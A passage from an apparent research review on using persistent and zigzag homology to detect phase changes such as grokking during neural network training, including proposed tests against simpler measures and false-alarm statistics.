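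Their bridges also differ from those proposed for checkpoints. They put the points for two neighbouring values of b into the same plane and joined any that were close together, regardless of which b they came from. This works because the coordinates keep the same meaning as b changes, whereas the coordinates of an activation space may not keep theirs during training.

Matching points by label avoids that problem for checkpoints, but it would probably have failed on the sugar model. The natural label there is the time of each measurement. The length of the cycle changes with b, so the hundredth measurement falls at a different place on the ring for each value of b and has different neighbours. The ring's bar could therefore break at each step, even though the ring would be there at every value of b. The same could happen in a network that kept a ring of inputs through training but changed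 their order around it.

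## Does topology change when training goes through a phase change?

Researchers have looked for changes in topology around several transitions in training, but always by applying ordinary persistence to each checkpoint separately. They reduce each barcode to a number, such as the length of the longest loop bar, and plot that number over training.

Most of this work dates from 2026. The 2023 survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, by Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, covers only three articles in its section on training dynamics, about loss functions and the paths that weights follow. Elsewhere, the survey describes how Muller and colleagues counted holes in activation graphs while training reinforcement-learning agents.

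### A jump can come from the score

A curve can jump even if nothing in the network does. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets a whole L-digit answer right with probability

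accuracy ≈ pᴸ.

For a five-digit answer, raising the chance p of getting each digit right from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the accuracy on whole answers from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong digits, 5(1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by the number of errors, the jumps disappeared. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right answer ranks first.

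Small test sets add to the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten, so slow early progress usually doesn't show in the score. The argument is about model size, but the arithmetic is the same if p rises during training.

Later work has narrowed this objection but not removed it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). Like accuracy, both measures improved only once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level.

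Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the random seed also affects whether a model learns a skill. They reset the last layers of a small language model in 80 different ways and trained each version further on the same mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions fell into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and one at 25% or above. The same two groups appeared when performance was measured with a continuous loss. On this account, a single run either learns a skill or does not, while the chance of learning it changes gradually with model size.

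However, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and Wang analyzed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Their analysis compares different finished models, so it can't rule out a sharp change within one training run. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in internal representations. They add that a sharp jump in ability can come from many components that each change gradually.

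The objection applies directly to topology. At a fixed distance threshold, each edge is either present or absent, so a tiny shift can make loop counts and zigzags jump, as in the example with months and tenses. The length of the longest loop bar in an ordinary barcode doesn't jump this way, because the stability theorem limits its change to twice the largest change in any distance. If that length rises sharply between checkpoints, either some distances changed fast or the checkpoints were too far apart to show a slow change.

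### One loop grows during grokking

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy that comes long after a network has learned its training examples almost perfectly. The standard example is modular addition, where the network outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Because the remainders wrap around from p − 1 to 0, a network can represent them as positions on a circle.

Tang and colleagues trained plain feed-forward networks (MLPs) and two-layer transformers, which are small versions of the networks behind language models. They set p to 113, 149 or 197 and showed each network 20%, 25% or 30% of the p² possible sums. They ran each setting with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps over 60,000 training steps.

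Their main barcodes come from the token embeddings, which they first centred and normalised. In transformers with p = 197, the longest loop bar stayed at about 0.08 during memorisation, then rose sharply to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalised. Networks trained on 30% of the sums generalised around steps 15,000 to 20,000, and those trained on 20% around steps 35,000 to 45,000. The loop also grew earlier in the networks trained on 30%. In MLPs, the longest loop bar reached 0.29 to 0.35. The curves are averages over seeds that may have jumped at slightly different times, so the rise could be sharper in single runs.

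The loop is probably not one clean circle. If the normalisation puts the points about 1 from their centre, 197 evenly spaced points on a circle would give a bar about 1.7 long. The team's Fourier analysis found that the embeddings settle on a few frequencies, which suggests an explanation. Each frequency k places the number a at the angle 2πka/p on its own circle. Together, several such circles form a higher-dimensional torus, which 197 points cover only thinly.

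The total length of the loop bars also rose, from about 20 to between 30 and 50. Since no bar was longer than about 0.08 at first, a total of 20 requires at least 250 loops among only 197 points. Even after grokking, the longest loop made up less than 1% of the total. The total therefore measures mostly short loops, and it can move in the opposite direction to the length of the longest loop.

In deeper layers, topology often changes when training goes through a phase change. The next table gives the Spearman correlations with test accuracy over training. These correlations compare rank orders and range from −1 to 1.

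| Cloud | Longest loop | Total of all loops |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, embeddings | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Transformer, layer 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Transformer, layer 2 | −0.23 | 0.80 |
| MLP, embeddings | 0.49 | −0.36 |
| MLP, hidden layer 1 | 0.56 | −0.68 |
| MLP, hidden layer 2 | 0.79 | −0.69 |
| MLP, hidden layer 3 | 0.76 | −0.72 |

The longest loop is a safer signature than the total because it grows with test accuracy in six of the seven clouds, while the total grows in the transformer and shrinks in the MLP. The MLP result also depends on p. In its third hidden layer, the total fell for p = 113 and 149 but rose slightly for p = 197. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026), which focuses on p = 97, also found that the longest loop in activation space lengthened sharply at grokking, well beyond what random clouds produce. The paper describes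 this as mathematical proof of a loop, which is too strong a claim for a finite sample.

To check whether long training alone could produce the loop, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformers still grokked, and the longest loop in the embeddings still followed test accuracy, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.80. With 20% shuffled, the networks did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlation fell to 0.08. That drop is weak evidence, because there is no rise in test accuracy for the loop to follow. The curves are more convincing, because they show the rise in the longest loop fading together with generalisation as more labels were shuffled, although training lasted just as long.

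The team also trained networks on MNIST handwritten digits, a task with no cyclic structure. The longest loop grew slowly and noisily, with no sharp transition. The total peaked between steps 25,000 and 50,000 and then declined, and no single loop came to dominate. The signature therefore seems specific to cyclic tasks, and there is no reason yet to expect it at other phase changes.

### Accuracy moved first

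A diagnostic is most useful if it changes before behaviour does. To test whether the barcodes did, Tang and colleagues measured how much the barcode and test accuracy curves each changed between neighbouring checkpoints, then found the time shift that best aligned the two series of changes. In the transformers that grokked, the barcodes lagged test accuracy by about 1,000 steps, or two checkpoints. In the MLPs, the best shift was close to zero. The barcodes therefore gave no early warning of the transition in either architecture.

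The plots that show the transformer's lag use the total length of the component bars. That total equals the length of the shortest set of edges that connects all the points, so it measures how tightly the points are packed. The loops could lag by a different amount. For the MLP, the team checked both components and loops, and all four statistics moved at about the same time as accuracy.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first finds a correct way to compute the answers and only then tidies its representation. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) fits poorly with this order. It worked out the algorithm that a network uses for modular addition and measured how much of it was present at each earlier checkpoint. In the main example, the network memorised the training data until epoch 1,400, then built the algorithm over the next 8,000 epochs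 while test loss stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, it discarded what it had memorised. By this account, the structure behind the circle exists long before test accuracy improves.

Both results could be right if the memorised material hides the circle, much as noise hid the circle in 50 dimensions. The loop would then become visible only once the network had removed that material, at about the time test accuracy rises. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could project the embeddings onto their final frequencies before computing the barcodes and check whether the loop appears early.

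Other measurements do change ahead of grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that a measure of loss-landscape curvature gives a lead time that grows roughly as t^1.27, where t is the time at which grokking occurs. A run that takes twice as long to grok would therefore give about 2.4 times as much warning. Evidence on the size of the weights conflicts. *ILDR* (2026) states that the weight norm typically shifts at or after the transition, which makes it a poor early sign. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the sum of squared weights was already falling while the algorithm formed.

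Finding an early change in hindsight does not show that it could have been used to forecast a phase change. The progress measures require knowing the algorithm the network ends up learning, so they can be computed only after training has ended. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence of internal warning signs is also retrospective. Barcodes have the advantage of not requiring this knowledge, but they have not yet given advance warning of grokking.

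### The same transition with the opposite sign

In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that total loop persistence usually falls when a network groks. They trained twelve two-layer transformers on modular addition and multiplication, with p equal to 97 or 113 and three seeds for each combination. For each run, they averaged total loop persistence over the checkpoints with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 50%, and again over the checkpoints with test accuracy of at least 90%. The average fell in ten runs, by between 7 and 90, and rose in the other two, by 3.7 and 4.5. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

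The two studies measured different things:

| | Tang and colleagues, main result | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Embeddings of all p numbers | Activations on 300 test inputs |
| Distances | Centred and normalised | Raw |
| Summary | Longest loop, and the total | Total |
| Change at grokking | Up | Down in 10 of 12 runs |

In the earlier study, the second layer of Tang's transformer is the closest match to the setting of Sun and colleagues, since it also uses activations on test inputs. The total there rose with test accuracy (correlation 0.80), so switching from embeddings to activations and from the longest loop to the total does not by itself reverse the sign of the correlation. The main remaining difference is the raw distances, although the training recipes and the number of points may also differ.

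Scale could easily have this effect. If a cloud shrinks by half without changing shape, the length of every bar halves, and so does the total. Networks that grok often have shrinking weights, and smaller weights can produce smaller activations. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) found that the average distance between neighbouring activations changed sharply near the transition, most of all in the deepest hidden layer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the fall under normalised distances. Repeating the analysis of their twelve runs with normalised clouds would be the obvious next step.

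Scale may not fully explain the drop, because the total also fell in the hidden layers of Tang's MLP when distances were normalised. One possible reason is that a network that has generalised treats all sums with the same answer alike. With p = 97, 300 random test inputs have only about 93 different answers, so 300 scattered points would gather into about 93 clusters. With fewer separate positions, fewer loops can form by accident, so the total could fall even as the loop through all the answers became clearer.

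### How much of the signal is scale?

Sun and colleagues mainly study training on wrong labels, and their experiments on this separate scale from shape more carefully. They gave some training examples random labels and tested whether they could tell how many from the barcode at epoch 10. For each of five combinations of data set and network, they fitted a straight line to predict this noise level from one measurement. R² is the share of the variation in noise level that the line accounts for.

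| Measurement | Mean R² | Range over the five |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation norm | 0.936 | 0.890 to 0.990 |
| Total loop persistence, raw | 0.908 | 0.871 to 0.927 |
| Diameter of the cloud | 0.790 | 0.566 to 0.972 |
| Total loop persistence, activations scaled to length 1 | 0.606 | 0.382 to 0.821 |
| Total for loops divided by total for components | 0.500 | 0.115 to 0.757 |

The mean norm is the average length of the activation vectors, and it takes almost no computing time. It fits the noise level better than the barcode does, and the gap widens to an R² of 0.892 against 0.729 without the runs that used fully random labels. Persistence also loses about a third of its R² when all the vectors have the same length. These figures all come from the data used to fit the lines, so they don't measure prediction on new runs. Still, anyone who reports that raw persistence tracks something during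 training should first check whether the norm tracks it equally well.

Normalisation can also change when an event appears. The team looked for the checkpoint after which networks trained on noisy labels had more loop persistence than networks trained on clean ones, in every seed and for the rest of training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this happened at epoch 30 with raw distances and at epoch 20 with each of four normalised versions. For an MLP on MNIST, it happened at epoch 30 with three of the five distance measures and never with the other two. If topology is used to date a phase change, the date could therefore shift by ten epochs, or the change could be missed, depending on how distances are normalised.

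Scale is only part of the explanation, however. In a test on images that human annotators had mislabelled, persistence after scaling to length 1 had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of wrong labels, compared with 0.30 for raw persistence. Another test compared equally sized groups of training images with clean and corrupted labels inside the same network, and found no difference in persistence at epoch 10. By epoch 50, the corrupted group had 1.29 to 1.37 times the loop persistence of the clean group. The ratio was still 1.23 to 1.28 after dividing loop persistence by total component persistence, which cancels any uniform change of size.

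This contrast appeared while the network still gave 71% to 79% of the corrupted images their original labels and only 7% to 11% the wrong labels it had seen in training, so the barcodes showed a difference that was mostly absent from the predictions. But topology may not be needed to detect this difference, because the spread of each class may be enough to explain it. When Sun and colleagues compared each class of images with a random Gaussian cloud that had the same average and the same spread in every direction, the persistence in excess of the clouds' did not differ detectably between the two groups.

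### An early peak in fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues studied larger models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each of TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B separately to give helpful answers, harmless answers and a mixture of both. They used 750 fixed prompts in three groups of 250, with a separate point cloud for each group. To see the start of training in detail, they saved a checkpoint every 5 steps up to step 50 for the smaller models and over a comparable early window for the larger ones.

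They measured how far the loop barcode D_t moved from one checkpoint to the next:

v_t = W₂(D_{t−1}, D_t).

The Wasserstein distance W₂ pairs bars as the bottleneck distance does, but it takes the square root of the sum of all the squared mismatches, so small shifts count too, not only the largest. This velocity rose and then decayed within the early window, peaking around steps 15 to 20 in Gemma and steps 5 to 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. In three of the models, the curves were nearly the same across three seeds. In several runs of the larger models, the peak came at step 5, the first interval measured, so any earlier rise would have been missed.

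To test whether the timing was more than chance, the team computed the share of all movement that fell in the first third of the window,

C = Σ_{t ≤ T/3} v_t / Σ_t v_t,

and compared it with the share after putting the checkpoints in random order. The real order gave a significantly higher share in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Gemma trained to be helpful, with p = 0.12.

This control shows that change came early, but not that it was a phase change. For example, if a quantity covers half the remaining distance to its final value at each step, 88% of its movement over nine steps falls in the first three, even though it never changes abruptly. Shuffling the checkpoints would spread out that movement too. The rise before the peak in the smaller models is better evidence of a distinct event than the share C.

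The timing differs from that in grokking. The team measured how fast the model's next-word predictions changed between checkpoints and compared the peak in that rate with the topological peak in nine runs. The topological peak came one checkpoint earlier in five runs and at the same checkpoint in four. This lead may be real, but it is uncertain because 5 steps is the smallest lead the checkpoint spacing can show, and runs of the same model are not independent. There was also often no visible change in behaviour to predict. The three base models refused about 2% to 3% of harmful requests throughout, and only Phi-3, which had already had instruction training, changed noticeably.

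The first peak also appeared in three simpler measures: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between its points. These returned to baseline sooner than the barcodes did. In Gemma, the movement of the centre and the change in variance had died away by about step 35, while the loop barcode kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistence tracks a continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures miss.

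The long tail could also be noise. A random Gaussian cloud of matching size and dimension produced about 238 loop bars. If each bar shifted by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance would be about 0.15, the same as if one bar had shifted by 0.15. The tail would be more convincing if it exceeded the distance between barcodes from two random halves of the prompts at the same checkpoint.

### What linking the checkpoints would add

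For grokking, a zigzag could show whether the dominant loop is the same one throughout training. The embeddings suit this method because each keeps the same label, a number from 0 to p − 1. If p = 113 and the network relies on frequency 5, the neighbours of 0 on its circle are 45 and 68. If the network switched to frequency 12, they would become 47 and 66. The longest loop bar would have the same length before and after, and the curves of Tang and colleagues would stay flat. A zigzag that joined only neighbours would end one bar and begin another, because the two rings share no edges. But for this task, a Fourier transform shows such a switch directly and with much less computation. The zigzag would be more useful where nobody knows in advance what the loop represents.

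In the fine-tuning study, the velocity depends only on the lengths and positions of bars. It would be zero if one set of prompts stopped forming a loop and another set formed one of the same size, but high if every loop kept its prompts and grew. A zigzag with the nearest-neighbour rule could distinguish these cases and show whether the long tail involves new loops or small movements in old ones. In the noisy-label study, it could show whether the images that form loops at epoch 50 already formed them at epoch 25.

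A zigzag at a fixed raw distance would make the conflict over grokking worse, because if a point cloud only shrank, its loops could fill in and their bars end, as with the shrinking circle of months. Normalising the clouds or using nearest neighbours avoids this, and either would help even without a zigzag.

A zigzag also cannot give a warning that is absent from the point clouds, or find a dominant loop in a network trained on MNIST if none forms. It may even make the timing less precise. Suppose that during grokking the main loop's bar widens steadily, from 0.50–0.58 at step 15,000 to 0.40–0.65 at step 20,000. Its lengths at those steps, 0.08 and 0.25, match those Tang and colleagues observed. A zigzag at distance 0.55 would already contain the loop at step 15,000, while one at 0.45 would record its birth at step 17,500 and one at 0.42 at step 19,000. The choice of distance alone would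 shift the recorded birth by at least 4,000 steps, four times the lag between accuracy and topology in the transformers.

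## How would one test a zigzag barcode against simpler measures?

Modular addition is the natural task for comparing a zigzag barcode with simpler measures, because researchers know what the network learns, can prevent it from grokking, and can train each network in minutes. Several of those measures already work well there, so a zigzag barcode would have to outperform them.

### Fourier measures

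*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the algorithm that earlier work found in networks that have grokked modular addition. The network scores each candidate answer c by summing

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

over a few frequencies k. Every term is largest when c is the right answer, so the sum peaks there. To measure how far a network relies on this algorithm, one can keep only the main frequencies and recompute its accuracy, or remove them and see how much accuracy it loses.

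Tang and colleagues did both for one transformer with p = 197. Both accuracies closely followed test accuracy, so they would have given little warning in that run, unlike in the earlier study of progress measures.

Fourier structure can also form in networks that never generalise. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied MLPs trained on modular addition with too many wrong labels to generalise. Their weights still largely had the phase relations that the algorithm requires. Idealised networks built with the phases from networks with 0.40% accuracy reached 95.8%. An alarm that responds to Fourier structure, or perhaps to a loop in the embeddings, could therefore go off in a run that never groks.

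### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient λ comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many different weight settings compute the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c and m are constants. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so by 32 when λ = 5 and by 1,024 when λ = 10. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. In a model with d parameters and no such redundancy, λ = d/2.

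*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tracked λ in small networks trained on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, λ peaked after the networks memorised the training data, then declined as they generalised. λ has an advantage over test loss because it can be estimated from training data alone. But a standard estimate of the loss surface's total curvature followed λ closely until the end of grokking and also peaked before generalisation, so λ had no clear advantage over it in timing.

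Estimates of λ come from random sampling around the current weights, and the sampler needs tuning. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on the same task but estimated λ, before and after the transition, only in the 168 that grokked. Estimating λ in the other 332 could have shown how often it gives a false alarm. In a second experiment, on another kind of small network, changing the rule for detecting transitions reversed the sign of the main result. Any test of a zigzag barcode should therefore fix its definition of a transition in advance.

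### Curvature and dimension

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* also tested its curvature measure on SCAN, where a network translates commands into actions, and on predicting how deeply brackets are nested. The measure rose before test accuracy at all five learning rates on SCAN and all six on the bracket task. These results alone don't show that the measure predicts grokking, because a measure that rises in every run, whether or not the network groks, will also rise before every grokking transition.

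Intrinsic dimension changes during language-model pretraining too. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) found that the largest change in Pythia came between steps 512 and 8,000. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracked a dimension measure across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The measure dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training. Neither result ties the change to a specific ability, so they don't show how well dimension would work as an alarm.

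### Loss and weight norm

Training loss needs no extra computation, but it may change too late. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. Each learned induction, the ability to continue a passage that appeared earlier in the same text. Each first formed an attention head that attends to the preceding word piece, which induction requires.

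The order in which the runs formed this head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned induction (Spearman correlation 0.977). A loss threshold, chosen with hindsight for the best performance, ranked the runs equally well. But the head gave a median warning of 975 steps, compared with 50 for the loss, a difference that rank correlations don't measure.

The weight norm has the opposite weakness. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) compared it with their own measure on modular addition in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. At each step, they recorded the log-probability of the right answer for 100 fixed training examples. They fitted a linear rule to how the distribution of these values changed over a short window, and used the rule's error, the residual, as an alarm.

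When each run was scored by the highest value a measure reached during training, the norm separated grokking from non-grokking runs with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.41 for the residual. Both measures were also tested as alarms during training, with thresholds set on other runs to give the same false-alarm rate. The residual triggered an alarm in 75% of the grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps, but the norm never triggered one.

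The norm's success may partly be due to the runs having different weight-decay settings. Weight decay shrinks the weights directly, so the norm may mainly have reflected the setting. In Howe's grokking experiments, a norm-based alarm lost all its lead when an intervention held the norm fixed.

Wang and colleagues also report detection, false alarms and lead together, which makes their study the closest model for a test of zigzags. The residual had to exceed a multiple of its usual level in that run:

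| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught early | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle rule, their main choice, raised almost no alarms on a different set of seeds and detected no grokking run early. The lead of 1,068 steps looks much less impressive given a false-alarm rate of one in two.

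### Choices to fix before looking at the barcode

Tang and colleagues' transformer would suit a first test, with p = 113, 30% of the sums used for training, and a checkpoint saved every 500 steps for 60,000 steps. The researcher could use a few pilot runs to make the choices below, then discard those runs.

| Choice | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probe set and layer | Embeddings of all 113 numbers | They are the whole population, and their labels never change |
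| Distance | Euclidean | It needs no alignment between checkpoints |
| Complex | Nearest-neighbour, with one k from the pilot runs | It ignores changes of scale |
| Bridge | Union, reported at checkpoint positions | Intersections would give the same bars there |
| Statistic | Loop turnover | It requires matching loops between checkpoints |
| Alarm | Turnover beyond a fixed threshold at two checkpoints in a row | One noisy checkpoint cannot set it off |

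If n_t is the number of loops at checkpoint t, and s_t is the number of bars that cover both t − 1 and t, loop turnover is

q_t = 1 − 2s_t / (n_{t−1} + n_t).

Turnover is 0 if every loop survives and no new one appears, and 1 if none survives. If two neighbouring checkpoints have 40 loops each but share only 10, the loop count is unchanged but turnover is 0.75. Nobody knows yet whether turnover rises or falls at grokking, so the pilot runs also have to determine which change should trigger the alarm.

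Turnover can be computed during training, because stopping a zigzag at checkpoint t cuts off the bars that are still open but doesn't change when they began. A bar's final length would not be a fair statistic for an alarm, because it depends on later training.

The event also needs a definition that does not depend on the barcode. Wang and colleagues used the first step with 99% test accuracy, which comes at the end of the transition. In the networks Tang and colleagues trained on 30% of the sums, the transition lasted from about step 15,000 to step 20,000. By that definition, an alarm at step 17,000 could count as about 3,000 steps early even though accuracy was already rising.

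A continuous measure avoids this. For example, the event could be the first time after memorisation that the median probability of the right answer on held-out sums exceeds 2/113, twice the guessing level, and stays above that threshold for two checkpoints. Also reporting the lead relative to 99% accuracy would allow comparison with earlier work.

An alarm counts as a detection if it comes after memorisation and before the event. In a run that never groks, any alarm is false. A test should report the lead time both in steps and as a share of the time to the event, because the number of steps depends on the training recipe. Halving the learning rate in Howe's experiments made the gap between head and induction 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came at about 84% of the time to the event.

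An alarm may give a good average lead time without using any information from the barcode. In Howe's 30 runs, induction always appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so an alarm set for step 5,000 would have preceded it every time. That alarm would also go off in every control run, and it could not predict which seeds would develop induction sooner. The test should therefore include the correlation between alarm time and event time among runs with the same settings.

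### Runs that never grok

The control runs should have the same weight decay as the grokking runs, since otherwise the two groups could easily be told apart by their norms. Permuting the training labels provides such controls. If all the labels are permuted, the network has no rule to learn. Tang's transformers, trained with 20% of the labels permuted, did not generalise within 60,000 steps, but they might have done so later. An alarm in one of those runs could therefore be a correct prediction, even though training ended before the network generalised.

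These partly permuted runs are the harder test because they may contain the circle without generalising. Howe found this problem in algorithmic grokking runs, some of which had formed the relevant structure but could not generalise. These blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs before their transitions, and no alarm kept its false-alarm rate below 5%.

The two types of control should have separate false-alarm rates. If a zigzag barcode raises no alarm when every label is permuted but raises one when 20% are, it may be correctly detecting the circle, in which case it detects structure rather than generalisation.

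### Does the zigzag add anything?

The most important comparison is with persistence computed separately at each checkpoint, because it shows whether following loops between checkpoints improves the alarm. The test should also include the length of the longest loop bar, since it has tracked grokking best so far. Every method should use the same checkpoints and the same number of pilot runs to choose its settings.

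Neighbour turnover, the share of each number's nearest neighbours that changes between checkpoints, is a simpler measure that also uses the labels but requires no homology. If it works as well as loop turnover, the benefit comes from matching the inputs rather than from following holes.

Shuffling the checkpoint order is a useful test but an easy one to pass, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so loops will usually survive longer in the real order even if the network never groks. Pairing the barcode from one seed with the test curve from another is a harder test. If an alarm based on the barcode predicts the other seed's transition just as well, it reflects only when transitions usually happen.

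Random clouds with the same size and covariance can show whether the signal goes beyond the spread of the points. Sun and colleagues used such clouds for single checkpoints. For a zigzag, drawing a new cloud at every checkpoint would make the test too easy, because the random points would have no continuity and their loops would rarely survive. The points need to move gradually instead:

x_i(t) = μ_t + Σ_t^{1/2} · g_i(t),

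g_i(t + 1) = ρ_t · g_i(t) + √(1 − ρ_t²) · e_i(t).

Here μ_t and Σ_t are the real cloud's mean and covariance at checkpoint t, and g_i(1) and every e_i(t) are independent standard Gaussian vectors. A value of ρ_t near 1 makes the points move slowly, so the researcher can choose ρ_t to make neighbours change as fast as they do in the network. If loop turnover still differs at grokking, neither the spread of the cloud nor the speed of neighbour changes explains the difference.

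If the complex uses a fixed distance, one can test whether a change in scale alone raises an alarm by taking the cloud from a single checkpoint, shrinking or enlarging copies of it to match the network's changing scale, and computing a zigzag from the copies. With a nearest-neighbour complex, this only tests the code, because rescaling a whole cloud doesn't change which points are nearest neighbours. Scaling each embedding to length 1 is a separate test, and it can change the neighbours under either rule.

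### How many runs are enough?

If none of n control runs raises an alarm, the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Control runs, all without an alarm | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 4.95% |

Five negative runs without a false alarm, the minimum Howe requires in each part of the data, are therefore too few to confirm that the false-alarm rate is within Howe's 5% cap. Howe's main claim rests on 33 blocked runs in which the final version of the rule raised no false alarms, a result compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 8.7%.

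Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without an alarm, or 93 runs with one. Even a detector with a true rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of raising no alarm in 59 runs, and a 76% chance of raising at most one in 93. The control runs used to set the threshold cannot count towards these totals.

The false-alarm rate must also be per run. If an alarm has an independent 0.1% chance of going off wrongly at each of 120 checkpoints, it will do so at least once in about 11% of runs.

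A test of detection also needs enough runs. Wang and colleagues detected four of five grokking runs, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 28% to 99%. When two methods are tested on the same runs, only the runs where they disagree help decide between them. Even if every disagreement favours the zigzag, at least six are needed for significance at the 5% level.

Training 59 controls is practical for modular addition. Tang and colleagues trained each network in 8 to 10 minutes on a laptop graphics card, so the controls would take 8 to 10 hours.

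### What checkpoint spacing hides

Loops that appear and disappear between two checkpoints go undetected. With checkpoints every 500 steps, a detected event could have happened at any time in the previous 500 steps. Both the alarm and the event have this uncertainty, so a measured lead of 1,000 steps could be anything from 500 to 1,500. The lag between accuracy and topology in Tang's transformers was similarly short. Requiring an alarm to hold for two checkpoints delays it by another 500 steps.

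Tang and colleagues saved the optimiser's state along with the weights, so a researcher with these files could restart a run shortly before the transition and save a checkpoint every 50 steps. The controls would need equally frequent checkpoints over the same part of training, since more checkpoints mean more chances for a false alarm.

Denser checkpoints can also change the barcode. A loop that briefly breaks between two of the original checkpoints may have one bar at the coarse spacing and two at the finer one. Turnover between neighbouring checkpoints will usually fall because the network has less time to change, so a threshold chosen for one spacing does not carry over to another.

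### Language models

Induction would be a reasonable second test because its transition is also fairly well understood. Howe's artificial language allows for controls, either by removing repeated passages from the training data or by using a one-layer network, which cannot learn induction. A zigzag barcode would have to beat the loss's lead of 50 steps and ideally approach the attention head's lead of 975.

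The controls here would also have to include difficult cases. Howe built another language in which looking at the preceding word piece is useful even without induction, and the attention-head alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn induction. All ten false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in copying at the same time.

Public checkpoints are less suitable. Pythia's are at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every 1,000 steps. All five Pythia suites that Howe examined acquired induction between steps 512 and 1,000, so it can't be dated more precisely from these checkpoints. Readouts, feature directions and intrinsic dimension also change most around then, so a burst of new loops would be easy to find but hard to attribute to induction. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) could not date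 when OLMo3 began learning word forms because the early checkpoints are not public.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes nine additional Pythia training runs with different seeds. Howe's argument that public suites cannot test forecasts for individual runs, because they have one run per configuration, is therefore too strong for Pythia as a whole. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also used several seeds each of GPT-2 small and medium. These runs could show whether an alarm repeats across seeds, but they provide controls only if some of them fail to learn the ability in question.

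Even a repeatable alarm is hard to score when nobody knows the transitions in advance. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) cites five stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a small language model. Over the first four, the model learns common word pairs, learns longer patterns, forms previous-token heads, and then forms induction heads. The main change in the fifth stage remains unidentified, so an alarm at its start could be a discovery or a false alarm.

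A blind test could help show whether the barcode's alarms coincide with changes in the network's behaviour. One team would fix the alarm dates from the barcode. A second team would receive the intervals around those dates, mixed with others of the same length from similar stages of training, and would look for changes in behaviour without knowing which intervals were which. If the second team found a change in eight of ten alarm intervals and three of ten others, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.
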